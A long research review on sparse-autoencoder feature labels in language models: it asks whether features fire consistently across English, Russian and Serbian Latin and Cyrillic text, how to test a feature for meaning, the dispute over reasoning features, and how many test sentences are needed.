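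The agreement between the two labelers shows only that the result doesn't depend on which labels passed the content filter, because both described features from the same pool, tested on the same sentences. The gap also remained when Karne removed the filter.

The Cyrillic disadvantage appeared in all six of Karne's subject groups, which include travel, science and politics, with ratios from 1.14 to 1.23. Some groups contain few names of people or places, so names are unlikely to be the cause. The gap also grew with depth in the smaller models, from 1.05 to 1.33 in the 12-billion-parameter model and from 1.00 to 1.18 in the 1-billion-parameter model, though the last interval starts at 1.00. Karne didn't repeat the label test outside the Gemma family.

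Tokenization may still contribute to the misses. The Cyrillic sentences have about 14% more tokens than the Latin ones, and Karne compared token counts only with feature overlap, not with misses. One could test this by checking whether features miss only the Cyrillic version of a sentence more often when it has many more tokens than the Latin version.

### What a miss means

A miss in Karne's test means the feature was off at the end of the sentence, but feature labels come from the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly, wherever they are in a text. A "diseases" feature might fire on the Serbian word for "disease" and be off again by the full stop. Karne's test would count this as a miss, but a monitor that checked every token would detect the mention of disease. Repeating the test on every token would show how much this matters.

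Features with good labels also fail to fire on some relevant text in English. Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 examples for each of about 2,000 features in Gemma 2 2B and had it write ten similar texts per feature. Among the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 for predicting activations, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The texts seem to have been suitable, since human judges rated 79% of those that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

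A miss in Serbian Cyrillic is therefore not always due to the alphabet, so the English, Russian and Serbian Latin miss rates are needed for comparison, despite their flaws.

Karne also examined 60 of the Serbian misses by hand, 15 from each layer and one per feature. Karne was the only annotator and knew each case's layer and alphabet. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences (95% interval 46–70%), and clearly present in 42%.

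In one of Karne's published examples, a feature labeled "mice" clearly failed, because it did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic. In another, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about prisoners whose demands were unclear to negotiators. That sentence hardly concerns emergency preparedness, so the feature's firing on the English and Russian versions is what needs explaining.

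In roughly four out of ten misses, then, the label seems to be incomplete. The feature responds to something the label doesn't mention, and does so less reliably in Serbian. These misses don't show that the feature failed to respond to the labeled concept in Serbian, because the text didn't contain it.

Karne's check doesn't justify reducing the Serbian miss rates by 42%, because it covered only misses. The labeled concept may be absent just as often from sentences on which the features fired, and removing every sentence without the concept would then leave the miss rates about the same. Checking the same number of hits, and of misses in English, would settle this. Either way, incomplete labels can't easily explain the Cyrillic disadvantage, since the Latin and Cyrillic versions contain the same concepts.

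Some features may also fail to fire because of feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in their place. In Cyrillic text, a feature for medical terms in Slavic languages might replace the general "diseases" feature. A monitor that relied on the general feature would then miss the text, even though the model had represented the disease. A researcher could look for replacements among features that fire on a Cyrillic sentence mainly when the expected feature doesn't.

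### Does training data explain the gap?

Karne argues that features work best on the kinds of text most common in training. Averaged over the four layers, the miss rates were 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic. English makes up around 45% of Common Crawl, Russian 5% to 6% and Serbian about 0.2%, so the languages with more text have lower miss rates. But English would probably have the lowest miss rate and Russian the second lowest even if training data had no effect, because Karne used those two languages to choose the features.

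The best evidence is again the comparison between the Serbian alphabets, but it is uncertain how common each alphabet is. In March, Karne treated the two as about equally common without giving a source. In a revised version of the June study, Karne added an estimate that Latin leads Cyrillic 70 to 30 on the Serbian internet. That estimate comes from a 2016 panel debate reported by the registry for Serbian internet domains. Both statements could be true, because people may write differently online than on paper, but a ten-year-old estimate from a debate doesn't measure how common each alphabet is in training data.

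If the estimate is right, Serbian Latin makes up about 0.14% of Common Crawl and Serbian Cyrillic about 0.06%. But the model is also trained on Croatian and Bosnian, which use nearly the same words in Latin letters, and on far more Russian, which uses Cyrillic but has different words. The explanation works only if familiar words matter more than familiar letters, which is plausible but untested.

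Common Crawl is also only a stand-in for Gemma 3's training data, whose language shares Google hasn't published. The SAEs had their own training text, and if Serbian Cyrillic was rare in it, they could have learned poor features for Cyrillic even if the model represents both alphabets equally well.

Training frequency alone doesn't explain why there is no gap at layer 16 either. Karne suggests that representations become more closely tied to the form of the text in deeper layers. Sun and colleagues linked some last-layer features to the first letter of the next token, which fits this suggestion because such features would likely differ between alphabets.

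In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) took English phrases that strongly activated features in Gemma 2 2B and machine-translated them into nine languages. The features fired less strongly in Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam than in languages with more training data, such as Russian and Spanish. Indonesian and Catalan use Latin letters, so the weaker activation isn't limited to unfamiliar scripts.

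The difference that Sin and colleagues found was largest at layer 6, at 26%, and fell to 20% by layer 25, the last layer, whereas the gap between English and Serbian in Karne's data grows with depth. The two studies measured different things, since Sin and colleagues averaged the strength of activations and Karne counted whether features fired at all. Machine translation errors could also have lowered the activations, and Sin and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are more likely for languages with less data.

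Testing a language usually written in Cyrillic would be more informative. Kazakh is a candidate, since Dobrovolskyi lists Cyrillic as its main script on the web. If features missed Kazakh more often in Latin letters, that would support the frequency explanation. If they missed it more often in Cyrillic, as with Serbian, the cause would more likely be something about Cyrillic itself, such as how the tokenizer splits it. The Latin spelling of Kazakh has changed several times in recent years, so unfamiliar spelling could affect the result.

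### Would multilingual examples fix the labels?

Karne proposes two untested remedies. Labelers could work from a feature's strongest examples in several languages, or the label could carry a warning if the feature fires inconsistently on equivalent texts.

The first remedy is not enough when a feature never fires on Serbian, because there are no Serbian examples to show the labeler. The labeler then can't tell whether the feature missed relevant Serbian text or the collection contained none. It would also need translations of the feature's strongest examples, marked to show where the feature did not fire. Then it could write "diseases, mostly in English and Russian" instead of "diseases".

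Part of the second remedy already exists. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* includes an interface that shows each feature's distribution over languages and a score for how multilingual the feature is. This would reveal a feature that fires only in English, but it can't distinguish a feature that fails in Serbian from one whose subject rarely comes up in Serbian text. Firing rates on translated sentences can distinguish the two, because the subject stays the same.

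As of October 2026, no published method seems to label a language model's features from multilingual examples. The closest is *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), which trained a separate SAE for each model and language on passages of written reasoning. GPT-4o labeled each feature from ten passages that activated it and ten that didn't, so some labels come from non-English text. But these SAEs reconstruct sentence embeddings from a separate model, LaBSE, and each covers a single language. The labels therefore can't show whether a feature inside a language model works across languages.

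*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes guidelines for writing labels that hold for a wider range of the texts that activate a feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a label from the feature's direction, without examples for that feature. But it uses reference labels, which a language model checks against examples of where features fire. If those examples are mostly English, the new labels could also miss what features respond to in other scripts.

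*SAEExplainer* tests whether texts written from a label activate the feature. This check would be easy to extend, because a language model could write those texts in several languages and scripts. A label that passed in English but failed in Serbian Cyrillic would then get a lower score.

Better labels wouldn't make the features more reliable. Someone monitoring a model for deception would learn from an accurate label that the feature often misses deception in Serbian Cyrillic text, but would still need another way to detect it there.

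## How can a single feature be tested for meaning?

To count as tracking a concept, a feature should keep firing when only the writing changes and stop firing when only the meaning changes.

Neither test is enough alone, because a feature that fires on every text passes the first and a feature that never fires passes the second. Karne's experiments included an easy version of the second test, using unrelated sentences. These sentences differ in words as well as subject, so even a feature that responds only to the token "snow" would pass. A harder version uses the same word with a different meaning.

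### Same word, different meaning

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests features for meaning using 1,112 pairs of English sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, its meaning differs. For example, "space" appears in one sentence about astronauts and in another about the gap between someone's teeth. Each shared word is a single token in GPT-2, so the token is the same in both sentences even when the meaning differs.

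For each sentence, the researchers recorded which SAE feature was strongest at the shared word. Ideally, this feature would be the same in every same-meaning pair and different in every other pair. These are the results for three public SAEs:

| Model | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meaning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 32 points |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 4 points |
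| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 4 points |

In GPT-2, the top feature distinguished meanings somewhat, though it stayed the same in most pairs where the meaning changed. In the other two models, it hardly distinguished them. With 556 pairs of each kind, a gap of four points could be due to chance.

Minegishi and colleagues also calculated how an SAE with randomly firing features would score. It would almost never pick the same feature twice, so it would get nearly all the different-meaning pairs right and nearly all the same-meaning pairs wrong. A reader could tell that it had learned nothing only from the gap between the two columns.

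The test's main limitation is that it uses only the strongest feature, which may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. In their own example, the researchers took two sentences containing "ball" and converted the top feature for each into the tokens it promotes. For a ball that rolls into a pocket, these included "player" and "hand". For a ball that people attend, they were "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". The researchers take "park" as a sign of the social event, but all five tokens continue "ball" into longer words, such as "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". This feature looks token-bound, yet the pair counts as a success because the two top features differ.

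The same sentences would work better for testing one chosen feature at a time. Serbian has words with two meanings that can be written in either alphabet. For example, *grad* (*град*) means both "city" and "hail", so a weather feature should fire on it in a storm report but not in a text about city councils.

### The dispute over reasoning features

The two tests are also central to a disagreement over whether SAEs have found features for reasoning. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. They picked ten words that express doubt, reflection or a search for alternatives and that were much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in ordinary solutions to the same problems.

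They then gave each feature $i$ a score:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{near}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{near}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{far}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{far}}.$$

Here $\mu_i^{near}$ is the feature's average activation near one of the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and $\mu_i^{far}$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words. The researchers kept 46 of the 200 highest-scoring features because their examples seemed to involve uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

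Features score higher if they fire near particular words, so the score can't be used to tell whether a feature represents doubt or just the words that express it. Galichin and colleagues therefore offer two further kinds of evidence. When they amplified one of the features, the model solved 66.7% of the problems in a mathematics competition, up from 53.3%, or four more problems out of 30. Amplifying other features lengthened the reasoning and brought smaller gains.

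They also searched for the 46 features in SAEs trained on other combinations of model and text. SAEs trained on the original Llama model with reasoning text had only 4% of the features, and those trained on the reasoning model with ordinary text had none. Using both the reasoning model and reasoning text produced 51% to 60%. This suggests that the features depend on how the reasoning model processes reasoning text. But a feature for the token "wait" could show the same pattern if the extra training had changed that token's direction in the model, because an SAE would need both the new direction and enough examples of the word to learn the feature.

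Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features directly by inserting tokens. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly, inserted a few of them into passages of web text, and measured the change with Cohen's d:

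$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{inserted} - \bar{a}_{original}}{s}.$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the feature's average activations with and without the inserted tokens, divided by $s$, the standard deviation within the two groups. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded with a $d$ of at least 0.2. For the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, the share was 77% on one dataset and 59% on the other.

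These figures include weak effects, and the researchers used the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations in their main results, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect, with a $d$ of 0.8 or more. However, a feature that never fires on the original passages can reach a $d$ of about 0.8 by firing at full strength on only a quarter of the altered ones. Reporting how often the feature fires would be clearer.

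For 248 features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had a language model search for counterexamples. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts until the feature stopped firing. None of the 248 features passed. The search shows that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. Even features with good labels fail on some suitable English texts, so it would help to know how many features for simple subjects, such as diseases, would pass the same test.

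The results don't fully refute Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but selected features differently, so the features they tested may not be among the 46. They also say that a feature could respond both to words typical of reasoning and to reasoning itself, or that reasoning could be spread over many features. Still, firing near reasoning words is too little evidence to call a feature a reasoning feature.

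### Why sparsity favors a fixed cue

Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why an SAE might represent "wait" more readily than reasoning. They write the activation for a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, and $g$ is everything that varies from one reasoning text to another, spread evenly over many other directions. If the SAE pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of its activations, the best code reduces the size of every component by $\lambda/2$ and drops any that would fall below zero.

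Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and $g$ covers 100 directions. The cue is concentrated in one direction, so it only shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so most fall below the cutoff of 0.25, and the code keeps about 0.2% of their combined squared length.

This simplified model ignores how SAEs learn their directions, and the researchers present it to motivate their tests. An alphabet would be a cue of this kind, since it is the same in every sentence. But the argument applies less to snow than to reasoning. If the language model already represents snow with a single direction in all its wordings, sparsity doesn't put that direction at a disadvantage.

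### What to insert when the feature is about snow

Inserting tokens needs more care when the feature is about an ordinary subject. If a researcher adds the word "snow" to a text about taxes, the text now mentions snow, so a good snow feature should fire. The researcher must therefore insert the tokens in a way that doesn't convey their usual meaning.

One option is to use the word in another sense, such as *grad*, which can mean "hail" or "city", in a text about city councils. Another is to test other words that share one of its tokens. If the tokenizer splits *sneg* into sne·g, *snebivljiv* ("shy") may also contain the token "sne". A feature that fires on *snebivljiv* but not on its Cyrillic form, *снебивљив*, is probably responding to "sne".

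### Features from a model that has learned nothing

High label scores can't replace these tests, because features from a model with random weights can also score highly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then labeled a sample of features and used the labels to judge which tokens activated them.

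In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels for the random version scored about as well as those for the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest model. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred. A feature can therefore get a good label just because the same token always enters the model as the same vector.

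Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features in the random models typically fired on one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

The random-model control can expose a bad test of meaning. A random model has learned nothing about snow, so if its features pass the test, the test must be measuring something else. The control can't identify which features of a trained model are token-bound, because the two SAEs have no features in common to compare. It also doesn't show that trained models have only token features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this.

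Nobody seems to have applied the control to scripts, although it would suit Karne's Serbian sentences well. With random embeddings, "sne" and "сне" have nothing in common, so digits, punctuation and similar lengths should be the only reasons matched Latin and Cyrillic sentences share more features than unrelated ones. A difference larger than these factors explain would reveal a flaw in the comparison. Restoring the trained embeddings while leaving the other weights random would then show how much of the similarity between scripts is already present in the embeddings.

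### A procedure for one feature

A quick look at the tokens on which a feature fires is a sensible start. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, sorted 2,048 GPT-2 features by type of token, such as letters or punctuation, and simple token counts gave cleaner groups than their more elaborate method. Counts like these can flag an obvious punctuation feature, but they can't establish that a feature has a meaning. For that, a researcher could proceed as follows:

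1. Write sentences about the feature's supposed subject and produce a version in each script. Include paraphrases that avoid the most obvious word, and don't reuse any sentences that helped to select the feature.
2. For each script, collect sentences on other subjects with similar numbers of tokens. A longer sentence gives a feature more chances to fire. Some of these sentences should contain the obvious word in another sense.
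3. Record whether the feature fires anywhere in each sentence, and also its highest value before the SAE applies its threshold.
4. Split the words at the same places in both scripts, as in the two-by-two experiment described earlier, and repeat the measurements.
5. Insert the feature's strongest tokens into unrelated text without their usual meaning.
6. Where the feature fails to fire in one script, search for another feature that fires in its place.
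7. Change the feature's activation while the model writes, and compare the effects across scripts.

The first two steps give a simple score for each script:

$$S = \text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

The hit rate is the share of sentences about the subject that make the feature fire, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other sentences that do. A perfect feature scores 100 points, and a feature that always fires or never fires scores 0.

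### Three invented features

Suppose three features all have the label "snow", and a researcher tests each on 200 sentences about snow and 200 other sentences per version. All the numbers here are invented. Each cell gives the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percent:

| Feature | English | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 − 95 = 2 | 96 − 95 = 1 | 98 − 96 = 2 |
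| B | 91 − 90 = 1 | 93 − 91 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C | 88 − 4 = 84 | 75 − 5 = 70 | 65 − 2 = 63 |

Feature A is dense, meaning that it fires on nearly everything, as its false alarms show. It has the highest hit rates in the table, so it would look like the best snow feature in a study that measured only hits.

Feature B is script-bound and fires on Latin text about any subject. Its scores are as low as A's, so the researcher has to look at the separate rates to tell the two apart. A fourth feature that scored 75 in Serbian Latin and 1 in Cyrillic would respond to snow, but only in Latin letters. Steps 4 and 5 would help show whether it depends on a particular token.

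Feature C tracks the concept but is weaker in Cyrillic, like many of the features in Karne's label test. Suppose that splitting the Latin words in the same places as the Cyrillic ones lowers the Latin hit rate from 75% to 72%. The position of the splits would then account for three points of the ten-point gap in hit rate between the alphabets.

C has fewer hits in Cyrillic but also fewer false alarms, as one would expect if all its values were slightly lower there and so crossed the threshold less often. To check, the researcher can calculate, for each alphabet, how often a random snow sentence gets a higher value than a random other sentence. This measure, called the AUROC, doesn't depend on any threshold. If it is 0.95 in both alphabets, C distinguishes snow equally well in both, and a monitor could use a lower threshold for Cyrillic.

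If the Cyrillic figure is clearly lower, the researcher would next look for a substitute. C misses 70 of the 200 Cyrillic snow sentences. The researcher would use half of these to find features that fire mainly when C doesn't, and the other half to check the best candidates. If one candidate fires on 24 of the 70 misses and almost never on other subjects, it and C together cover 154 sentences, or 77%, which is about C's hit rate in Latin script. The SAE would then have divided the concept between two features, as in feature absorption, and anyone monitoring for snow would need both.

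The last step tests how C affects the model's output, rather than what it detects. The researcher would switch C off in sentences where it fires and measure how much less likely the model becomes to continue with words about snow. They would also switch off another feature of similar strength for comparison. If C has the same function in both alphabets, switching it off should have similar effects in each.

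Amplifying C is less conclusive. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, which may lead to longer reasoning even if the feature represents only the word. Amplifying a feature for the token "snow" could likewise produce whole paragraphs about winter.

### How many sentences are enough?

With too few sentences, a difference like the one between 75% and 65% could easily be chance. If the researcher uses different sentences for the two scripts, the number needed per script is

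$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.65 \times 0.35]}{(0.75 - 0.65)^2} \approx 326.$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Using the same sentences in both scripts is more efficient, because only sentences where the feature fires in one script but not the other carry information about the difference. The researcher needs about 140 sentences in total if these make up 18% of them, and about 230 if they make up 30%.

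Karne's 300 sentences are too few to test most features individually, because they cover many subjects, with only a few sentences on each. The results describe groups of features, and testing a snow feature separately would require well over a hundred new sentences about snow. A language model could write them, but native speakers would have to check the Serbian, as they did for Karne. Sentences from one model also tend to resemble each other, so 200 of them may contain less information than 200 from different writers.

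At the 5% significance level, a researcher who tests 1,000 features with no real difference between scripts would find about 50 apparent differences by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 1,000, but each feature then needs about three times as many sentences as it would in a single test.
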